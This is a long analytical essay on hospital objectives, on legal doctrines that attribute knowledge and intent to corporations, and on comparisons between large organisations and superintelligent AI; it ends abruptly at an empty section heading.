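The Northridge earthquake of 1994 left several hospitals near Los Angeles unusable. California responded by ordering all its general hospitals to strengthen buildings at risk of collapse, or stop using them, by 2008 (2013 with an extension). By 2030, every building has to be usable after a strong earthquake. Chang and Jacobson (2009), in *Using Cap-and-Trade to Regulate Hospitals' Provision of Essential Services*, cite an estimate that meeting these requirements would cost between $45 billion and $110 billion. The state offered no direct financial help. The work has gone slowly, and according to RAND, 2,717 buildings in 395 hospitals still needed upgrading in September 2018.

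The mandate is a good test of what hospitals want because it imposes a fixed cost. A hospital owes the same amount however many babies it delivers or scans it performs. If s stands for the hospital's choice of services, then

profit = R(s) − C(s) − F,

where R is revenue, C is the cost of providing the services, and F is the cost of the building work. Since F is the same for every choice of s, it lowers the profit from each choice equally. Whichever choice was most profitable before the mandate is still the most profitable, so a hospital that wants only profit should leave its services alone.

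Suppose a hospital can offer maternity care and an addiction clinic as well as surgery, and the building work costs it $3 million a year.

| Services | Yearly surplus before the mandate | Yearly surplus after the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery only | $6 million | $3 million |
| Surgery and maternity | $4 million | $1 million |
| Surgery, maternity and addiction clinic | $1 million | −$2 million |

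A hospital that wants the highest profit offers only surgery in both cases. A hospital that wants to offer as many services as it can without making a loss starts with all three and then has to close the addiction clinic. If the work cost $7 million a year, no choice of services would break even and both hospitals might shut. So a hospital's closure is much weaker evidence of what it wanted than a change in its services.

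Chang and Jacobson measured each hospital's exposure to the mandate by how strongly geologists expect the ground to shake at its location. They didn't use the condition of the buildings, because a hospital with crumbling buildings may already have been short of money. They compared hospitals within the same county, where the risk can vary a lot over short distances. Most of California's hospitals date from between 1940 and 1970, when people knew little about local earthquake risk, so the best-run hospitals are unlikely to have picked the safest sites.

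Most of the hospital characteristics that Chang and Jacobson checked were unrelated to the risk, but hospitals on riskier sites were less likely to take part in county programmes for poor patients. About half of all hospitals took part, and each standard deviation of additional risk was associated with a chance of taking part that was 11 percentage points lower. This complicates using the mandate to study charity care, because the hospitals with the biggest bills may already have had a different attitude to charity.

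About 13 per cent of the hospitals in Chang and Jacobson's sample closed between 1996 and 2006, and they argue that the mandate was driving many hospitals in the most dangerous areas to close or merge. In a companion paper on the mission of nonprofit hospitals, they found that surviving for-profit hospitals with larger bills kept much the same services. Nonprofits expanded profitable services, such as MRI scans and intensive care for newborns, and government hospitals gave less free care.

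Chang and Jacobson reject two models of the nonprofit hospital: the "for-profit in disguise", which wants only profit, and the pure altruist, which wants only to do good. The growth in scanning suggests that the nonprofits had been passing up some profit before the mandate, which is hard to reconcile with either model. A for-profit in disguise would already have been earning that money, and an altruist could have earned it and spent it on free care.

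Several other models also fit this evidence. A hospital that had neglected its profitable services because its doctors preferred more prestigious work might do more scans once it had to pay for the mandated construction. So might a hospital whose administrators had been avoiding hard work. New buildings could also explain some of the growth, since most hospitals rebuilt instead of strengthening what they had, and a new building is a convenient place for a new scanner. But for-profit hospitals also had to meet the mandate, so this explanation works only if nonprofits rebuilt differently.

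The prediction for a profit-seeking hospital also assumes that it can borrow. If lenders refuse to finance the building work, even a hospital that wants only profit may have to change its services to raise cash quickly. The for-profit hospitals apparently didn't need to, which supports the assumption.

### Nonprofits with for-profit neighbours

If a nonprofit hospital had a fixed idea of which services its community needed, we might expect it to offer much the same services whoever owned the hospitals nearby. Horwitz and Nichols tested this in *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?* by comparing which services each type of hospital offered, and how much of its income it kept as a surplus, across markets with different shares of for-profit ownership.

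Nonprofit hospitals in markets with more for-profit hospitals were more likely to offer profitable services and less likely to offer unprofitable ones. Nonprofits' margins did not differ significantly between markets with more and fewer for-profits, but for-profits had higher margins in markets with more of them. Horwitz and Nichols think this fits best with the idea that nonprofits want to produce as much care as they can.

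A nonprofit hospital might use its profits from heart surgery to pay for a psychiatric ward. If a for-profit hospital opens nearby and takes half the heart patients, the nonprofit must find another source of profit or shrink the ward. It may do some of both, and end up with the same margin but services more like its rival's. An observer who looked only at the services might conclude that the nonprofit had started to want profit, when it still wanted the same things but could no longer pay for them all.

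Hospital ownership changes slowly, which weakens this research. For-profit companies owned 17.6 per cent of urban hospitals in 1988 and 19.2 per cent in 2005, according to the blog Healthcare Economist. Researchers therefore have to rely heavily on comparing different places. Companies may choose places where patients have good insurance, and good insurance would make profitable services attractive to a nonprofit even without for-profit neighbours.

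### When a nonprofit hospital becomes for-profit

Conversions of nonprofit hospitals into for-profit ones come closer to a direct test, because the building, the town and many of the patients stay the same. Herpfer and colleagues studied 5,064 American hospitals that were nonprofit (private or public) when the data began. Between 1991 and 2019, 509 of them became for-profit.

Comparing these hospitals before and after they converted would be misleading. Nonprofits usually convert after years of poor results, often as a last resort before closing. A hospital that cuts its emergency department after converting might have had to cut it anyway.

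To deal with this, Herpfer and colleagues used state laws that make conversion harder. They scored each state from 0 to 3, with one point each for requiring approval by the attorney general, approval by another state agency, and a certificate of need. States' scores changed 29 times during the period, and hospitals were less likely to convert when the score was higher. The researchers then used only the differences in conversion that the laws predict. This method, which economists call instrumental variables, isolates the effect of converting if the laws affect emergency departments only by allowing or preventing conversions. They found no sign that the laws affected ordinary mergers, or that the results depended on states where hospitals had lobbied for the laws.

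After conversion, hospitals spent less on emergency care, treated fewer Medicaid patients and were less likely to offer social workers. They cut intensive care beds for patients who were not having surgery and added beds for patients who were. They also spent less on buildings and wages. This is roughly what we would expect if a hospital had stopped wanting to provide care that loses money.

The direction of the effects is more credible than their size. Herpfer and colleagues estimate that increasing a hospital's likelihood of being for-profit by one standard deviation cuts its emergency spending by $55,000 per bed, although the average hospital in the sample spends only about $40,000. A yes-or-no variable has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so a full conversion is a change of at least two standard deviations and would cut spending by at least $110,000 per bed, nearly three times what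 the average hospital spends. The researchers suggest that the estimate is large because it reflects hospitals in serious financial trouble, which may be part of the explanation.

The researchers also looked at when hospitals invested in buildings and equipment, a subtler sign of what they want. For-profit hospitals invested more than nonprofits when healthcare shares were doing well, while nonprofits invested more in counties where the number of uninsured people was growing. This fits the idea that the two types of hospital respond to different kinds of information, and that growth in uninsured patients gives a nonprofit a reason to build in a county and a for-profit hospital a reason to build elsewhere.

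Overall profit did not rise significantly after conversion, even though the hospitals cut costs and did more surgery. They also lost donations and government grants and had to pay taxes. So a hospital can pursue profit harder without becoming more profitable, which makes its profits a poor measure of how much it wants them.

Conversions also affected other hospitals, raising visits and costs at nearby nonprofit emergency departments. The federal screening rule left these departments little choice about taking the patients, so the extra visits are better evidence of what the converted hospital stopped doing than of whether its neighbours wanted to be charitable.

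The main difficulty in interpreting these results is that conversion changes several things at once. Of the hospitals that converted, 57 per cent were independent beforehand and only 17 per cent afterwards. Most conversions therefore put a hospital into a chain, with new managers and a new head office. State laws that block conversions also block these other changes, so the researchers' method can't fully separate the effect of wanting profit from the effect of joining a large for-profit chain. Comparing hospitals that joined for-profit chains with similar hospitals that joined nonprofit chains would help.

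### Purchases by private equity

Private-equity firms backed about a fifth of the conversions that Herpfer and colleagues studied. Such a firm typically borrows much of the money to buy a company and aims to sell it at a profit within several years. If any kind of owner makes a hospital want profit more strongly, we would expect a private-equity firm to do so.

In *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity Acquisition*, Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023) compared Medicare patients at 51 hospitals bought by private-equity firms with those at 259 similar hospitals that were not. After the purchases, conditions that patients acquire in hospital, such as infections and injuries from falls, became 25 per cent more common than the trend at the other hospitals would predict. Falls rose by 27 per cent, and infections from central lines (tubes placed in a large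 vein) rose by 38 per cent, even though the hospitals were placing fewer lines.

Deaths in hospital fell slightly, but the hospitals were treating somewhat younger and less poor patients and transferring more of them elsewhere. Thirty days after patients left, the difference in deaths had disappeared.

The patients' falls are better evidence of what the hospitals' new owners were willing to risk in pursuit of something else than of what they wanted. Even a hospital that cared only about profit would have a reason to prevent falls, because they cost money and invite lawsuits. To learn what the owners were pursuing, we have to look at the decisions that came before the falls.

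In *Hospital Staffing and Patient Outcomes After Private Equity Acquisition* (2025), Kannan and colleagues found that hospitals cut salary spending in emergency departments by about 18 per cent, compared with similar hospitals, after private-equity firms bought them. Deaths among Medicare patients in those departments rose by about 7 per 10,000 visits, or 13 per cent. The cuts suggest that the hospitals gave money more weight relative to safety than before, although the study can't show whether managers foresaw the deaths.

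Private-equity firms also choose which hospitals to buy. Kannan and colleagues matched the hospitals on size, location and other recorded characteristics, but a firm may know that a hospital is about to decline for reasons that don't appear in the records. A hospital with large interest payments on the debt from its purchase might also cut nurses to avoid bankruptcy, even if its owner cared a great deal about patients.

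### What keeps a nonprofit's goal in place

If nonprofit hospitals do want something besides money, we might wonder why they keep wanting it. A for-profit company's shareholders can replace directors who lose interest in profit, and another company can buy the firm and run it differently. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors usually choose their own successors.

*Control Without Ownership* (Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios, 2025) compares how for-profit and nonprofit hospitals are governed. For-profit hospital systems have 9 directors on average, while nonprofit systems of similar size have nearly 20. The typical independent director of a for-profit system earns $270,000 a year and owns $594,000 of its shares. Directors of nonprofits are usually unpaid and tend to have less experience of healthcare or finance.

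Lewellen and colleagues found that executives' pay at nonprofit hospitals rose with profits and was unrelated to the quality of care or the amount of charity care. An executive who followed only her pay would try to make the hospital more profitable. Tying pay to profit may be sensible, since profit is easy to measure and a bonus for "serving the community" would be hard to calculate. But it means that the chief executive's bonus isn't what keeps a nonprofit providing unprofitable care.

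The threat of takeover doesn't seem to protect the mission either. Each year, hospital systems acquire about 4.8 per cent of for-profit hospitals, and the rate for similar nonprofits is 2 percentage points lower. Among hospitals with poor finances, nonprofits are half as likely as for-profits to be taken over. A nonprofit that gives poor care or little charity is no more likely to lose its independence than one that does well on both. Chief executives and directors often leave after a takeover, so they have a personal reason to worry about one, but only bad financial results make it more likely.

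Government oversight accounts for more than half of the gap in takeovers. Lewellen and colleagues estimated this both by comparing hospitals in local markets that cross state borders and by following states as their attorney general's party changed. Strict oversight reduced takeovers of good and bad performers alike, and led some struggling hospitals to close. So the state protects a nonprofit from buyers without checking very closely whether the hospital still serves its purpose. In over half the states, according to one count that Lewellen and colleagues cite, the attorney general's office has fewer than four employees to oversee all the state's nonprofits.

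Herpfer and colleagues think taxes are a large part of why hospitals cut services after converting to for-profit status. To keep its federal tax exemption, a hospital must meet several conditions, such as running an emergency department open to everyone, accepting Medicaid patients and spending any surplus on facilities, care, training or research. The exemption had required many of the services that hospitals cut after converting.

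This gives us a rival explanation for most of the differences between owners. A nonprofit may run its emergency department because it wants to help people who cannot pay, or because it wants the tax exemption. *The Convergence Between For-Profit and Nonprofit Hospitals in the United States* presents a model in which all hospitals have identical objectives and differ only in how much they can gain from each legal form. Each hospital chooses the form that benefits it most. A hospital with few uninsured patients nearby could meet the conditions for exemption cheaply and become a nonprofit, while a hospital with many might do better to pay taxes and turn some of them away.

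A change in the tax rules could help show whether nonprofit hospitals run emergency departments because they want to provide emergency care or only because they want the tax exemption. If Congress let them keep the exemption without running an emergency department, hospitals that had wanted only the exemption would begin to close theirs. If others kept theirs open at a loss, that would be better evidence that they wanted to provide emergency care. Services that already go beyond what the exemption requires are useful evidence for the same reason, provided they don't bring in donations or goodwill worth more than they cost.

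### Whose wants the studies measure

Behaviour can rule out the simplest accounts of what hospitals want. It is hard to explain nonprofits' response to the earthquake mandate if they want only profit, or their use of California's payments for the poor if they want only to help the poor. Working out which mixture of other wants they have is much harder. For example, a hospital that wants prestige and one that wants to provide excellent care will both buy the best equipment and need money to pay for it. The two would behave differently only where good care brings no prestige, such as in a well-run clinic for bedsores.

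Even if we knew the mixture of wants behind a hospital's behaviour, we would still have to find out whose wants they were. Burton Weisbrod's research, summarised by Northwestern University's Institute for Policy Research, illustrates this problem. Weisbrod found that nonprofit hospitals offered the same profitable services as for-profit hospitals, and many others. Three measures of chief executives' incentives, including their total pay, could explain about half of the difference in services.

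Half of the apparent difference between hospitals' wants may be a difference in their chief executives' incentives, but somebody also designed those incentives. A board that wants more charity care may pay its chief executive a flat salary so that she isn't tempted to cut that care. Her wants would then explain the hospital's behaviour, and the board's policy would explain why her wants have that effect. Weisbrod's result therefore leaves open whether the hospital is following its chief executive's wants or she is following the hospital's.

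Economists estimate what a hospital is trying to achieve from how many patients it treats, what it spends and which services it offers. This method can't establish whose aim it is, because the estimate would be the same if we replaced "the hospital" with "the administrator" in the formula. A more precise estimate would help us describe the aim, but we still couldn't tell whose it is.

Conversions can't show how much the people in charge and the profit target each contribute to a hospital's behaviour, because both change together. Using a smaller set of hospitals, Herpfer and colleagues found that conversion was associated with a 27-point increase in the chance that the board included someone with a business or law degree, and a 38-point fall in the chance that it included a doctor. The new directors may have brought a desire for profit with them, or the owners may have already set a profit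 target and chosen directors who could meet it.

Chief executives' retirements would be more useful to study than hospital sales, because a hospital keeps its owner, its tax status and most of its rules when its chief executive retires at the usual age. Researchers could check whether its unprofitable clinics stay open after she leaves. Otero and Munoz, whom Herpfer and colleagues cite, found that chief executives affect death rates at the hospitals they manage. This doesn't show that a hospital's aims change with its chief executive, because a good one can save more lives than her predecessor while pursuing the same aims.

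## What an organisation can know and intend

An agent acts on beliefs as well as wants, and in a large hospital the information behind a belief is often scattered. Suppose one of the invented chain's hospitals buys new pumps to give patients painkillers after surgery, but a wrong setting makes them deliver too much. Over three months, five patients die on the surgical ward, where two deaths would be normal. All five were old or very ill, so no single death looks odd. The pharmacy sees that orders for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, have tripled. The quality office has four letters from families who found their relatives strangely hard to wake. Nobody connects the deaths, the orders and the letters. Did the hospital know that its pumps were dangerous?

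Each department had only weak evidence. Suppose 1 new pump model in 1,000 has a setting this dangerous, and that such a setting would make the extra deaths 5 times as likely, the extra orders 10 times as likely and the letters 20 times as likely. By Bayes' rule, the ward should then put the chance that the pumps are to blame at about 0.5 per cent, the pharmacy at about 1 per cent and the quality office at about 2 per cent. Someone who had all three pieces of evidence, and could treat them as independent, would multiply the odds by 5 × 10 × 20 = 1,000, put the chance at about 50 per cent and stop using the pumps that afternoon. The hospital held strong evidence of the danger, though nobody in it had good reason to suspect the pumps.

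### Held, available or acted on

When we say that a hospital knew something, we may mean only that the information was somewhere in the building. The hospital had the evidence about the pumps, so it knew about them in that sense, but by the same standard a library would know everything in its books.

We may mean instead that the information had reached people who could act on it. If an analyst had combined the figures and put them in the medical director's weekly report, the director could have withdrawn the pumps. But she might have skimmed the report and done nothing. On the functional account, a hospital believes its pumps are dangerous only if the information guides what the hospital does.

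The same information can guide one decision and have no effect on another. In the example, the pharmacy's computer reorders naloxone whenever stock runs low, so the hospital responds to the overdoses by keeping the antidote in stock, but it goes on using the pumps. So it is clearer to ask what a hospital knew for the purpose of a particular decision.

A hospital that did not know about a danger may still be at fault because it should have known. Lawyers call this negligence, and courts have to distinguish it from knowledge because many serious offences require the defendant to have known or intended something. When the defendant is a company, a court needs a rule for deciding whose state of mind, or what else, can count as the company's knowledge or intention.

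### Any employee, or only the people at the top

The broadest rule counts whatever any employee knows as the organisation's knowledge, provided the employee learned it in the course of the job. The trial judge gave the jury this rule in the case that an American federal appeals court, the First Circuit, decided on appeal as *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Some Australian statutes have a similar rule. The law professor Elise Bant explains in *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (2025) that they treat the states of mind of a company's officers, employees and agents as the company's own, but only if one person had the entire state of mind required.

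Nobody in the hospital knew about the pumps, so under this rule the hospital didn't know either. But if a technician had found the wrong setting and kept quiet for fear of being blamed, the hospital would have known, even though everyone who could withdraw the pumps still didn't.

English courts traditionally used a much narrower rule, which counts only the people who represent the company's "directing mind and will". As Bant notes in *Catching the corporate conscience* (2022), these are the board, the managing director and perhaps a few other senior people. The technician's knowledge would not count. Bant quotes the legal scholar James Gobert's complaint that the rule works best where it is least needed. In a clinic with two doctors, the people in charge probably know what is going on, but in a chain of twelve hospitals, bad news may never reach the board.

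The United Kingdom has recently widened this rule. The law firm HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences* reports that a change in December 2023 made companies liable for economic crimes by their senior managers. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, extends this liability to every kind of offence. If a senior manager commits an offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of her authority, the organisation commits it too. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in managing or organising all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to do so.

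The hospital's medical director would almost certainly qualify as a senior manager, and the head of pharmacy might. But under section 250, a senior manager has to commit the offence herself for the hospital to be guilty. If the offence requires knowledge, three senior managers who each have a third of the evidence about the pumps would not make the hospital guilty.

Liability under the section also doesn't depend on how well the hospital is organised. Hargreaves (2026) points out in *Section 250* that an organisation can't defend itself by showing that it had reasonable procedures. A hospital with an excellent reporting system could therefore be guilty because its medical director read a warning and criminally ignored it. A hospital could also escape liability because it had no reporting system and nobody senior ever found out. Section 250 makes the organisation guilty of the manager's offence,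 but leaves open whether the organisation shared her state of mind or knew anything.

### Adding up what employees know

The Bank of New England case is the best-known example of a court adding together what different employees knew. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. Banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000. The bank did not report McDonough's transactions until 1985, after it received a grand jury subpoena. Failing to report was a crime only if it was wilful, so the jury had to decide what the bank knew.

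The judge told the jurors that if employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, the bank knew all of it. On appeal, the bank argued that this instruction would allow a jury to convict it for poor internal communications. The First Circuit disagreed, reasoning that corporations divide their work and knowledge into small components, and that the total of those components is what the corporation knows. Otherwise, a company could plead innocence whenever no single employee knew everything relevant.

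The judge did not let the jury construct an intention to break the law in the same way. To conclude that the bank had acted wilfully, the jurors had to find either that an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown what she called "flagrant organizational indifference". She told them to judge indifference by considering whether the bank had taught its staff the law, checked that they followed it and responded to warnings.

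The evidence went well beyond facts scattered among employees. A teller testified that the head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew the withdrawals had to be reported and once chose not to report McDonough because he was "a good customer". Staff suspected that he was a bookmaker. The bank had also sent its branch managers and head tellers a memo about customers who made several transactions in a day. So the case does not show that a court would convict a company if each employee knew only some of the facts and none knew enough to be at fault.

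Yet the jury convicted the bank and acquitted Murphy and another head teller of aiding its offences. These verdicts are consistent if the jurors thought the bank as a whole had been flagrantly indifferent, but we can't tell, because juries don't give reasons.

If we add up what the hospital's employees knew, the hospital knew about the deaths, the naloxone orders and the letters. It is less clear that it therefore knew about the pumps. In the judge's example, each employee knew part of a single requirement, so combining what they knew gives the whole requirement. What the hospital's employees knew is evidence for a further conclusion, which somebody still has to draw. A court that says the hospital should have drawn it is accusing the hospital of negligence.

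Adding up members' beliefs also works badly as a theory of what an organisation believes. If the technician thinks the pumps are dangerous and the ward manager thinks they are safe, their combined beliefs are contradictory. To find out which view the hospital holds, we have to see whether it keeps using the pumps.

### Reading a state of mind from a system

Australia's federal Criminal Code allows a court to find that a company authorised or permitted an offence if its "corporate culture" encouraged or tolerated it, without first looking for a person who did so. Bant reports that the lawyers who devised this provision drew partly on Peter French's work on corporate decision-making.

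Bant's own proposal, "systems intentionality", is more precise. She argues that a company's intentions are in its systems of conduct, the organised methods by which it gets things done. Because these systems embody the intentions as well as reveal them, we don't have to treat the systems as clues to some hidden corporate thought.

Bant compares a company's conduct to following a recipe. Someone who follows a cake recipe intends to make a cake, and must know something about flour and eggs. If pancakes come out instead, that may be a mistake the first few times. But if they keep following the same steps and start selling the pancakes, they intend to make pancakes, whatever the recipe is called. When a company's official policy differs from what it does, Bant thinks courts should go by what it does. They can look at training scripts, bonuses, refund terms and how staff handle complaints. An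 informal habit also counts once experienced employees start teaching it to new ones.

Bant uses this approach to define several corporate states of mind:

- **General intention.** A company that runs a system intends the conduct that the system organises.
- **Specific intention.** If a system is of a kind to produce a certain result, and always or usually does, a court may find that the company intended the result.
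- **Knowledge.** A company knows the broad outline of its system and whatever it must know to run it.
- **Recklessness.** A company is reckless if it intends some conduct, foresees a risk of harm and unreasonably goes ahead. A court can establish foresight from an obvious risk, or from repeated harm that the company does nothing to investigate or correct.

Staff had set the pumps wrongly, so the test would not show that the hospital intended to give overdoses. But the hospital does know that its pumps deliver opioids and that too much can stop a patient's breathing. If it had no procedure for checking new pumps, and deaths continued without anyone investigating, a court might call it reckless.

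The case for calling the hospital reckless is weakest at the beginning, before anyone has counted the deaths. Even if harm happens repeatedly, it may be fairer to call the hospital negligent until some part of it notices the pattern. The case for recklessness would be much stronger if the hospital had switched off a safety check because the check slowed down operations.

### The college that removed its safeguards

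Under a loan scheme, the Australian government paid a training college directly for each eligible student. The High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024) says the college knew there was a risk that unsuitable people would enrol, or that people would enrol without realising it, and still be enrolled when the fees fell due. The college had safeguards against this and removed them. The ACCC, the consumer regulator that sued, dates the change to September 2015 in *High Court dismisses Captain Cook College’s appeal against systemic unconscionable conduct finding* and says its purpose was to secure more government funding.

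The High Court upheld the finding that the college's conduct was "unconscionable". Justice Gordon wrote that corporations "'think' and act through systems". According to Bant, Gordon and Justice Edelman each relied on the college's systems to find that it had acted knowingly and intentionally. In Edelman's view, a court can do this without evidence about a responsible individual whose state of mind it assigns to the company.

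It is less certain how far the whole court accepted this approach. Cheong reports in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine* that two more of the seven judges supported Gordon's reasoning. Bant, more cautiously, says this is arguable, and she accepts that the court endorsed her model only in part and only for the issues in the case.

As with the bank, at least one person knew a great deal, so the case was not a pure test of organisational knowledge. The High Court also upheld the finding that Blake Wills, chief operating officer of the college's parent company and for a time the college's acting head, was "knowingly concerned" in the college's conduct. A harder case would be a college that lost its safeguards through a series of small software updates whose overall effect no single manager understood.

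*Rethinking Public Responsibility* (Bant 2025) applies Bant's test for an organisation's state of mind to Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that used automated calculations to demand repayment of welfare benefits. Ministers and senior officials said they had been mistaken or ignorant, but Bant argues that the scheme itself suggests a culpable organisational state of mind that goes well beyond their individual failings. The same kind of argument could apply to a public hospital whose software kept turning away patients who were entitled to care.

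### Two disputes involving HCA

In a real hospital case, the court may not have to decide what the organisation knew. A year after HCA bought Mission Hospital, the mayor of Asheville published an open letter in the city's largest newspaper about her concerns over patient safety and the departure of doctors. Buck cites later reports that 18 patients were harmed and 4 died in 2022 and 2023 because of alleged violations of standards of care. The reports described patients waiting in hallways, patients not getting the oxygen they needed, and delays in drawing blood.

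The mayor's letter raised a general worry about safety with HCA's managers two years before these events. It doesn't show that they foresaw particular deaths, or that anyone with power over staffing took the letter seriously. The state sued HCA for breach of contract. A company can usually break a contract without knowing or intending it, so the state could win without proving anything about HCA's state of mind. Bant's test would require different evidence, such as how reports of harm travelled through the company and whether staffing changed after the first deaths.

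An older dispute, from when the company was called Columbia/HCA, bears more directly on what the company knew. American hospitals send Medicare an annual report of their costs. James Alderson, a former hospital finance officer, alleged in a lawsuit that the company prepared two versions, one to send to Medicare and one to keep for working out how much it would have to repay if auditors rejected the doubtful claims. The US government joined the suit.

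A company that sets money aside in case a claim fails is acting on the information that the claim might fail, regardless of who holds its finance posts. It doesn't necessarily know that the claim is false, since a careful company would also set money aside for an honest claim under an unclear rule. In this case, two of the company's subsidiaries pleaded guilty to criminal charges over billing and other practices in 2000. The company settled the civil claims about its cost reports in 2003, so no court ruled on what the second set of reports showed about its state of mind.

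### Are these only devices for assigning liability?

The legal rules can lead to different conclusions about the same hospital from the same facts. If only the technician knows about the pumps, the hospital knows about them under the broad rule but not under the traditional English one. When section 250 came into force, British companies became liable for more of their managers' crimes, although nothing inside the companies had changed. This suggests that the rules are tools for deciding whom to punish, as philosophers who accept only "as if" corporate minds would expect. Bant calls her model "inherently doctrinal, legal and practical" and takes the law's treatment of corporations as persons for granted.

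The objection is convincing against the rules that treat an employee's knowledge as the company's or add several employees' knowledge together. The technician's secret does not affect what the hospital does, so it is hard to see how the hospital could believe it in any sense other than a legal one.

This objection is less convincing against the systems test, because a system helps cause the behaviour the court is judging. If the college had replaced all its enrolment staff but kept the new process, people would have gone on enrolling without realising it. If it had kept the staff but restored the safeguards, fewer people would have done so. These are causal claims, and they would be just as true in a country with no law against unconscionable conduct.

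But the systems test can misclassify a side effect as an intention. Chemotherapy often makes patients' hair fall out, but no hospital intends this, since any hospital would switch to an equally good drug that didn't cause hair loss.

The college is a harder case than the hospital, because it gained fees from people who had enrolled without realising it. Their enrolment looks more like a means to the money than an unwanted side effect. The court did not have to settle this. As the law firm Ashurst notes in *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct*, the college was liable even without evidence that its decision-makers wanted students to come to harm. That rule may protect students well, but it leaves open part of what the college intended.

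The best candidate for knowledge that belongs to a hospital itself may be the reverse of the pump example. Suppose a hospital's prescribing software limits the dose of a drug because, fifteen years ago, a pharmacist discovered that higher doses damaged patients' kidneys. She has since retired, and nobody now working there knows the reason for the limit. It still protects patients, so the hospital is acting on information that none of its staff have.

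Its claim to know this is weak, though. If the manufacturer changes the drug so that high doses become safe, the software will keep enforcing the limit. A hospital that had recorded the pharmacist's reason, and reviewed the limit whenever the drug changed, would have a much better claim to know why the limit was there.

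## How far a large organisation resembles a superintelligent agent

A hospital can act on information that none of its staff have, and treat more illnesses than any one of its doctors could. Because organisations can outdo their members in these ways, some writers compare them with artificial intelligence. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) argued that we already share the world with artificial agents, namely corporations, though he thought there was little risk of intelligent robots taking it over.

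Kuipers started from a textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them. A corporation gathers information, makes plans and spends money to carry them out. Some of its knowledge is in databases and memos, but most is in its members' minds and skills. He argued that a large corporation is a different agent from even its most powerful member, because Apple was able to fire its founder, Steve Jobs. He also counted nonprofits, unions, churches and governments as agents of this kind, so any hospital chain would qualify.

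Kuipers called corporations intelligent but didn't call them superintelligent. He thought they lacked imagination and were far worse than gifted individuals at designing new things. Later essays and videos often describe large companies as existing superintelligences whose goals differ from humanity's. Some people who accept this conclude that companies need much tighter control, while others conclude that AI is nothing to fear, since companies have made so many people richer. Both conclusions depend on how closely companies resemble a superintelligent agent.

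### Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways in which a system could be far more intelligent than a person. *Superintelligence 5*, part of a reading group's guide to the book, summarises them:

- A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind does, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, and it far outperforms any existing system across many general domains.
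- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do work that other animals can't.

Organisations come nearest to collective superintelligence, because they become more capable mainly by adding people and coordinating them. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, a company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But no company could program an operating system in one minute, so companies lack speed superintelligence. They also seem to lack quality superintelligence. Einstein discovered general relativity, but ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to.

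Even so, Bostrom's definition excludes every present-day company, because it compares a system with the best ones that now exist. To qualify, a hospital chain would have to far outperform every other organisation, not just a doctor, and in many fields besides medicine. Bostrom remarks that humanity today might look close to superintelligent by the standards of the Pleistocene, when people lived in small bands.

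This moving standard makes sense if the worry is about a system that could overpower everyone else, since that depends on how able everyone else is. It is more awkward if an AI system would be dangerous at a certain level of ability whatever else existed at the time, because we might then expect an organisation at that level to be dangerous too.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a more concrete standard in *From AGI to ASI*. They describe a superintelligence as a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The system would also finish sooner, perhaps in a tenth of the time. They note that such a group would be about the size of a large corporation, so by this standard a superintelligence has to outperform roughly what a large corporation could do.

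### Work that many people can share

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has compared corporations with a superintelligence one property at a time. He thinks corporations far outperform individuals at tasks that many people can share. No Boeing engineer working alone could design an airliner anywhere near as good as the company's.

Hospital chains do very well by this measure. HCA had 2.3 million admissions in 2025, or about 6,300 a day. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* points out that a hospital can also perform many more kinds of procedure than any one person who works there. Specialists can make more treatments possible, and they can also make a single treatment better. A kidney transplant needs a surgeon, an anaesthetist and a laboratory that can match tissue, and hardly anyone could do all three jobs well.

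Yudkowsky rates corporations much lower at tasks that are hard to divide. If a company the size of Microsoft had needed to win at the board game Go in 2010, before computers played it well, it would have played at about the level of its strongest player. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov won an internet game against thousands of people who chose their moves by vote.

A hospital chain's biggest decisions are probably more like choosing a move in Go than designing an airliner, because they can't be fully divided among specialists. Different people can study the population, the rivals and the building costs for a new hospital, but somebody has to judge whether the whole plan makes sense. The chain may choose no better than its best executive would, and it will choose worse if she can't persuade the board.

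A chain could try to do better by asking many people for plans and picking the best one. Suppose that we can score plans for quality, and that the scores are normally distributed with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If everyone thinks independently and the board always recognises the best plan, the results are:

| People who propose a plan | Average score of the best plan |
|---|---|
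| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 115 |
| 100 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 132 |
| 320,000 (HCA's whole staff) | 146 |

Asking 100 people is much better than asking one, but going from 1,000 people to 320,000 adds only 14 points. Real chains would gain less, because their managers read the same reports and have similar ideas. The board may also fail to recognise the best plan. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, one of its most important moves looked like a mistake to expert commentators, so a committee of Go players would probably have rejected it.

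Science may show a similar effect on a larger scale. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* estimates that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blames the way scientists organise their work. Others reply that earlier scientists had already made the easiest discoveries. If they are right, the fall is weak evidence of how much adding people helps.

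### Experiments on groups and individuals

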